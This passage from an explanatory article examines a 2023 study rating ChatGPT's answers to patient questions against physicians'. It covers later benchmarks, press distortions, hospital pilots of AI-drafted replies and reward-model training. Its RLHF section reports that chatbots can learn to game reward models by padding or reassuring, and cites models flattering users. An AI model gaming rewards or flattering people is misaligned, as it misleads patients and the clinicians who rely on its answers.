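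Like the quality rating in the 2023 study, the overall score combines accuracy with completeness, communication and other qualities, so these percentages aren't rates of correct answers. The score can also miss unsafe advice. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* that a reply loses points for such advice only if a physician had listed that particular advice in the criteria beforehand, and no list can cover every kind of bad advice.

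OpenAI also scored answers written by physicians on the same test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, while answers they wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 matched or beat the physicians in all five areas of the test. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in a chat style. Critics had made much the same objection to the Reddit comparison.

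OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to ChatGPT's free users since May 2026, with physicians replying to representative health conversations. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access but couldn't use AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 replies, with accuracy as its own category, and rated the model above the physicians on every criterion. The model also missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for information it needed. The physicians in the 2023 study were rushed, unpaid volunteers, but those conditions can't explain the 2026 result.

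Draelos and colleagues measured how often chatbots give wrong or dangerous answers, which an average rating above physicians' does not show. In late 2024, they asked four free chatbots 222 questions of the kind patients type into a search engine, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Fifteen physicians, who did not know which chatbot had written each answer, compared it with what a board-certified physician would write. They labeled an answer "problematic" if it fell short of that standard, and also "unsafe" if it could harm a patient who acted on it.

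Problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43.2% for Meta's Llama, and unsafe answers from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o. Only one physician judged the answers to each question, so a strict or lenient grader could have shifted the figures, and the Hannover results suggest that physicians can differ a lot on what counts as an error. The study also didn't include answers from physicians, who would also have given some problematic answers. Many questions were so short that a safe answer had to begin by asking for more information, but the chatbots of the time tended to answer immediately.

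All four of those models are now about two years old. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and sorted its questions by the type of error they tested for. On average, the models failed 76.3% of the questions on incorrect treatment advice and 49.5% of those on missing critical information. Those averages include weak models such as GPT-4o-mini, which failed almost all the questions on inappropriate recommendations. GPT-5 did better than most models on every type of error.

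Invented facts have become less common. OpenAI's automatic monitoring of health conversations in ChatGPT found that the share of replies with a possible factual error fell by 71% over two months in 2026, although that doesn't show how many such replies remain. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models on Japanese-language conversations about stroke care. The models tested in October 2025 produced 27 hallucinations, or unsupported false statements, and those tested in June 2026 produced six. The newer models still made three mistakes that the researchers classed as critical.

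## How the result was used: news reports, draft replies and model training

Ayers and colleagues concluded from the 78.6% result only that AI assistants "may be able to aid in drafting responses to patient questions", and wrote that definitive conclusions about their use in clinics would need further research. They also mentioned the "frequent overhyping of new technologies", citing two articles on Google Flu Trends, a service that tried to track flu from web searches and became a standard example of overconfidence in big data.

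Many people repeated the result without the caution that came with it. Hospitals have since tested chatbot drafts of replies to patients, and so far the drafts seem to make clinicians feel less burdened without reliably saving them time. Developers could also train chatbots on ratings like those in the study, but the chatbots might then learn to write longer, more reassuring answers as well as better ones.

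### How the result was retold

The Qualcomm Institute announcement already made stronger claims than the paper. Its headline said that ChatGPT "outperforms physicians", and it described the study as asking whether ChatGPT could "respond accurately to questions patients send to their doctors". The study did not measure accuracy separately, and its questions came from a public forum. Further down, the announcement included more cautious comments from two people. Adam Poliak, one of the paper's authors, said the solution "isn't throwing your doctor out altogether", and Michael Hogarth wanted clinics to introduce these tools within a randomized controlled trial.

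The word "outperforms" spread in writing about the study. Allegretto used it in the opening sentence of *Is ChatGPT more empathetic toward patient questions than physicians?*, and Healthcare Economist put it in the title of a blog post published the day after the study, *AI outperforms physicians in answering patient’s questions* (2023). On whether patients prefer answers from AI or from physicians, the post said "the answer is AI", although no patients had graded the answers.

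The Washington Examiner's *AI scores higher on empathy than human doctors* (2023) reported that ChatGPT's quality "was rated at 78.5%" and the physicians' at 22.1%. Those figures are the shares of answers that averaged at least 4 out of 5. Readers who took them as marks out of 100 could think the physicians failed badly, but the physicians' average was between "acceptable" and "good". The article included criticism from Stanley Goldfarb of the group Do No Harm, who objected that the study didn't check accuracy and that its authors had ties to data companies. He also wished they had shown examples of ChatGPT's better answers, apparently unaware that the paper prints six exchanges, five of which ChatGPT won.

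Coverage in the British doctors' magazine Pulse was better. Its article, *ChatGPT gives ‘more empathetic’ responses to patient queries than doctors*, kept "more empathetic" in quotation marks, included the authors' call for more research and quoted three of the outside critics. One reader used ChatGPT to write a comment saying that GPs have too little time to be empathetic, and then disclosed this.

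Some errors have lasted for years. *The hope and the hype of artificial intelligence for syncope management*, published in 2025, mistook the clinician graders for patients. In July 2026, a Quartz article about chatbots as therapists gave 52 words as the median length of the physicians' replies. That figure is the mean, and a few long replies probably pulled it above the median. The mistake is easy to make because the 2023 paper prints the figure with an interquartile range, which usually accompanies a median.

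Quartz also made errors that favored the critics. It stated as fact that the chatbot's advantage "came from the length of its responses" and that the doctors wrote briefly because they had other patients to see. The 2023 data can't establish either claim, and when later researchers limited the length of chatbot replies, the chatbots mostly still led, but by less. But Quartz was right that a rating of one written reply is little evidence of whether a chatbot could support someone through months of therapy.

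The mistake of thinking that patients judged the answers matters most in practice. A hospital that wants to know how its patients would react to AI-written replies could easily take the 78.6% as an answer. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) correctly said that a small team of health professionals had done the judging, and then asked patients themselves.

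### Draft replies in hospital inboxes

UC San Diego Health, the authors' hospital, was among the first to try their proposal of having AI draft replies for clinicians to review. Christopher Longhurst said in the 2023 announcement that it was starting to do so. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, built the feature into its product using OpenAI's models.

When a patient's message arrives, the software sorts it into a category, such as a question about test results or a request for a refill. It then sends GPT-4 the message, instructions for that category and some details from the patient's chart. At Stanford, those details included the patient's age, allergies and the note from the last clinic visit. The clinician sees the draft beside the message, can click "start with draft" or "start blank reply", and must send any reply themselves.

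Four hospital systems have studied the use of AI-drafted replies to patient messages. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) studied physicians at UC San Diego, and *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studied clinicians at Stanford. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used computer logs from NYU Langone, a large New York health system. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed physicians in 14 specialties at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands.

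| Hospital | Design | Effect on time | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego | 52 volunteers, randomly assigned to start at once or three weeks later, plus 70 colleagues without drafts | Reading 21.8% longer; writing 5.9% shorter (not significant) | Replies 17.9% longer |
| Stanford | 162 clinicians, five weeks before and five weeks during, no control group | No significant change | 20% of available drafts used; lower task load and exhaustion scores |
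| NYU Langone | Logs from 75 staff over about ten months | Turnaround 6.76% faster | 19.4% of drafts used; slightly more steps per message |
| Groningen | 16 weeks, no random assignment | Faster drafting, offset by longer reading | Drafts used in 58% of replies |

#### Time

Of the four studies, only UC San Diego's used random assignment. Tai-Seale and colleagues measured reading time from when a physician opened a message to when they began a reply, so it includes time spent looking at the draft. In the group that got drafts immediately, median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31. Median writing time in that group fell from 70 seconds to 60 in the first three weeks, then rose to 65 in the next three. In the group that got drafts later, median writing time rose from 64 seconds to 71 after the drafts arrived.

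The team designed the study to detect a 20% reduction in time. The 95% interval for writing time runs from 16.6% shorter to 6.2% longer, so a reduction that large is unlikely, at least with the drafts of 2023. The estimates combine all three groups, including the 70 colleagues who hadn't volunteered, so the comparison was only partly randomized. The study covered only the first few weeks of use, when physicians were still getting used to the drafts.

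In two of the printed examples, much of the courteous wording came from the AI draft, and the physician spent the time rewriting the medical content. One patient's knee had improved, but their elbow hurt. The draft mentioned a possible X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept its opening sentence, about being glad the knee was better, and rewrote the rest to say that an X-ray was unlikely to show much and that an examination should come first. Another patient had written about a prescription, vaccines and a trip to Thailand. The physician kept the draft's pleasantries but replaced its offer of a new prescription with a question about the dose and its side effects.

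The faster turnaround at NYU is harder to interpret because staff chose when to use a draft. They may have used drafts mostly for simple messages, which are quicker to answer anyway. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds a message and cautions that the effort of reviewing drafts may cancel it out. The software also drafted a reply to every message, but staff never answered 80% of them, so any time they spent looking at drafts for those messages was wasted.

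#### Why clinicians ignored most of the drafts

The share of drafts used at Stanford varied widely by job. Clinical pharmacists in primary care used 44% of their drafts, while primary care physicians and advanced practice clinicians used about 15%. The overall figure of 20% is an average that counts each clinician equally, however many messages they had. Across all messages, clinicians used about 14% of the drafts.

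Better instructions to the model helped somewhat at NYU, where use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20%. Physicians there preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. At UC San Diego, some physicians disliked the "overly nice" tone, but another liked the empathy and said it "makes me feel better sending it".

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, which compared AI drafts with real replies. The study found that errors and unneeded detail in the drafts created extra editing, and that tailoring drafts to the individual physician reduced it. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." The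 study estimated editing from the texts and didn't time clinicians at work.

The choice of system matters too. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages and preferred those from two systems run by the hospital over Epic's drafts. The gap was largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. The clinicians also expected to spend less effort editing the hospital systems' replies, though nobody timed the editing in this study either. Results from 2023 and 2024 may therefore understate what a well-configured current system can do.

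#### Burnout

Garcia and colleagues found the most encouraging result for clinicians, the kind of relief that Ayers and colleagues had hoped for. Clinicians' average task load score fell from 61.3 to 47.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, and their work exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4.

The drafts probably don't account for all of the 14-point drop in task load. The average clinician used only 8.6 drafts in five weeks, fewer than two a week, so the drop seems large even if unused drafts also helped. The study had no control group, fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys, and those who did may have been the most enthusiastic. The five weeks, in July and August, may also have been less tiring than the five weeks before them.

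The clinicians agreed, before and after the pilot, that the drafts would save time, but the logs showed no saving. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published from 2023 to 2025, of AI drafts. Many clinicians in those studies also perceived less burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing. Drafts could still be useful if they made a tedious job feel easier without making it faster, but showing this would take a randomized study that measures burnout over months.

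#### What the drafts get wrong

NYU's health system first ran the software and collected its drafts without showing them to clinicians. Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues then asked 16 primary care physicians to rate drafts and real staff replies without knowing which was which (*Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages*, 2024). On a five-point scale, drafts and staff replies scored about the same for information (3.53 and 3.41), and drafts scored higher for style (3.70 against 3.38). The physicians considered 69% of the drafts and 65% of the staff replies better than starting from a blank page.

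Small and colleagues contrasted this with the 2023 study, in which ChatGPT's answers were rated good or very good 3.6 times as often as the physicians' answers. Length could explain some of the difference, since the staff replies averaged 65 words and the drafts 91, a much smaller gap than on Reddit. Epic's instructions also discourage the model from giving confident medical advice, which may be why the physicians more often called its drafts irrelevant or unhelpful. The comparison left out many messages that a reader could not assess without the patient's chart, which are probably the hardest to draft replies to.

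The raters barely agreed with one another. The intraclass correlation was 0.11 for information, 0.09 for style, and close to zero for whether a draft was usable. A draft that one physician would send may therefore not suit another, which could partly explain why use was so low.

*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* assessed AI replies against standards for good medical communication. Of 139 replies to general messages, 51% did well at building rapport, but only 6% at responding to emotion. 37% fell short at gathering information, for example by not asking a useful follow-up question. A friendly reply can thus miss what is upsetting the patient, and an overall empathy score might not reveal this.

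Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* describes a 2024 study in which 58% of GPT-4's draft replies to patients were acceptable without editing, but 7% would have been unsafe if sent unchanged. The proposal depends on clinicians catching the unsafe drafts.

In 2023, Anthony Cohn told the Science Media Centre that people tend to trust a machine too much, especially when it is usually right, and suggested planting false drafts to check that clinicians were still paying attention. Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 20 primary care physicians and 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty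 drafts unedited. Three-quarters of the physicians thought the drafts were safe to use.

If 7% of drafts were unsafe and clinicians missed two-thirds of those, nearly 5 in every 100 replies that began as a draft would be sent with a dangerous flaw. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different tests with different kinds of error, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But as Cohn argued, fewer mistakes could also make clinicians less watchful.

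#### What patients thought

Cavalier and colleagues surveyed members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Each of the 1,455 respondents read up to three invented exchanges, about a medication refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 wrote each reply. The researchers told some respondents that a human wrote it, others that AI wrote it, and the rest nothing. As in Ruben's experiment, the label was sometimes false.

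Respondents rated the AI replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale, 0.28 higher for usefulness and 0.43 higher for how cared for they felt. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when replies were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human. Both effects are small, and at least 75% of respondents were satisfied whether AI or a human had written the reply.

This survey is fairer evidence about patients than the 78.6% figure, but it compared only three AI replies with three human ones, one pair for each topic. More respondents would make the average ratings of those six replies more precise, but a different physician's reply to the same three patients could have changed the result. The AI replies were also longer.

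Hospitals face an awkward choice about the label, because disclosing the use of AI slightly lowers satisfaction. Cavalier and colleagues still favoured disclosure, arguing that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from. In a follow-up survey, the most popular wording was that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". UC San Diego's replies carried a similar notice by default.

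### Ratings as a training signal

Nello Cristianini saw another use for the 2023 ratings. He told the Science Media Centre that they "could easily become part of the training" through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for making a model produce answers that people prefer. It usually works as follows:

1. A language model writes two or more answers to the same question.
2. People read the answers and choose the better one.
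3. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. They adjust it until the answers that people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
4. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually stops it from drifting too far from its earlier writing.

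People never read most of the answers in the last step. If the reward model has learned to give high scores to the wrong thing, the chatbot will learn to produce it.

#### From preference rates to reward scores

Reward models commonly rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts choices between pairs into scores. If p is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are their scores, then

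ln(p / (1 − p)) = r(A) − r(B)

The left side is the log-odds of preferring A. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. The log-odds depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

The preference rates from the 2023 study can illustrate this, including those for the longer physician replies.

| Physician replies included | ChatGPT's preference rate | Odds | Gap in reward |
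|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.6% | 3.67 to 1 | 1.30 |
| Longer than the median | 71.4% | 2.50 to 1 | 0.91 |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% | 1.63 to 1 | 0.49 |

This example is hypothetical. Ayers and colleagues collected the ratings to compare answers and did not train a model on them. A real reward model would score each answer separately, and training one would require far more than 585 judgements.

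The formula measures the size of the gap but doesn't explain it. ChatGPT's answers were longer than the physicians', and Ruben's assistants found them more validating, more structured and less hurried. A reward model could assign higher scores for any of these features, as well as for the medical content, and still predict the graders' choices.

A reward model that only counted words could fit these three figures reasonably well without any medical knowledge. ChatGPT's answers were 159 words longer on average, so a score gap of 1.30 would make each extra word worth about 0.008. For the longest quarter of physician replies, the difference in length was perhaps 80 words. The model would predict that ChatGPT's answer is preferred about 66% of the time in that group, which isn't far from the actual 62%. A chatbot trained on the model's scores could add 100 words of padding to an answer, and the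 model would predict that the padded version is preferred to the original 69% of the time.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained language models with a reward based purely on length and reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary human feedback training. They traced this mainly to reward models that had learned a bias towards length from people's choices. The language models were small by current standards, and developers can now correct for length, for instance by comparing answers of similar length. Reassurance is harder to correct for because it is harder to measure.

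The toothpick exchange shows how reassurance could go wrong. The graders preferred ChatGPT's answer despite its misleading sentence about the toothpick having passed, and a reward model trained on that choice would score the whole answer higher, including that sentence. Chatbots already tend to be agreeable. Quartz describes a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which 11 leading models sided with users 49% more often than people did, even when users described something dishonest or harmful.

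The preferences also depend on the graders' task. Ayers's graders chose between finished answers and mostly picked the longer one, but physicians at NYU, who had to check and send the drafts, favoured short ones. A model trained on the 2023 choices might therefore write very differently from one trained on clicks of "start with draft".

#### Checklists written by physicians

One alternative, used by OpenAI's HealthBench, is to score answers against a written list of criteria. Each criterion adds points for something the reply should do or subtracts them for something it shouldn't. A language model checks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. Developers can use such a score to train models as well as to test them.

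A made-up checklist for the question about bleach in the eye shows how scoring answers differs from simply choosing the better one. It might give a reply 5 points for advising the person to rinse the eye, 3 for specifying at least 15 minutes, 5 for recommending urgent care for severe pain or changes in vision, and 2 for mentioning Poison Control. ChatGPT's answer would earn 13 of the 15 points, missing only the 2 for Poison Control. The physician's would earn 7, for the rinsing and Poison Control. ChatGPT's answer still scores higher, but readers can see why, and its apology earns nothing. They can also see what each answer needs to add.

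Checklists still give long answers an advantage. If most criteria reward including a piece of information, a long answer has more chances to meet them, and a model trained this way may learn to mention everything that could be on the list. Negative points for irrelevant or alarming material can limit this, but only if the physicians anticipate that material, which is the gap that Draelos and colleagues pointed out. The model that checks the answers can also make mistakes, and a chatbot trained on its grades may learn to exploit those mistakes.

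The physicians who write the lists may also disagree, but a dispute over a specific criterion is easier to settle than one over an overall impression. For example, a clinical guideline can be used to settle whether a toothpick could still be in the body after a few hours. Urgency can also be partly checked, because guidelines list the warning signs after a head injury and researchers can follow patients to see who needed emergency care. Physicians' ratings of "information quality" are a much weaker check, as the low agreement between Small's raters suggests.

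Scoring the qualities of an answer separately makes it easier to treat them differently. When Cornelisse and colleagues rated answers in ten areas, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed significantly in only two, references and empathy. A reader or a computer can check whether a reference exists and supports the claim, but neither can use a guideline to settle whether a reply sounds kind.

The patients who will read the replies are the obvious judges of tone, but even their ratings depend on who they think wrote a reply. The Duke respondents felt more cared for by the AI's replies, but they were less satisfied with any reply when they believed AI had written it. A developer who collects ratings without revealing the author would be training the chatbot for readers who don't know AI wrote its replies.
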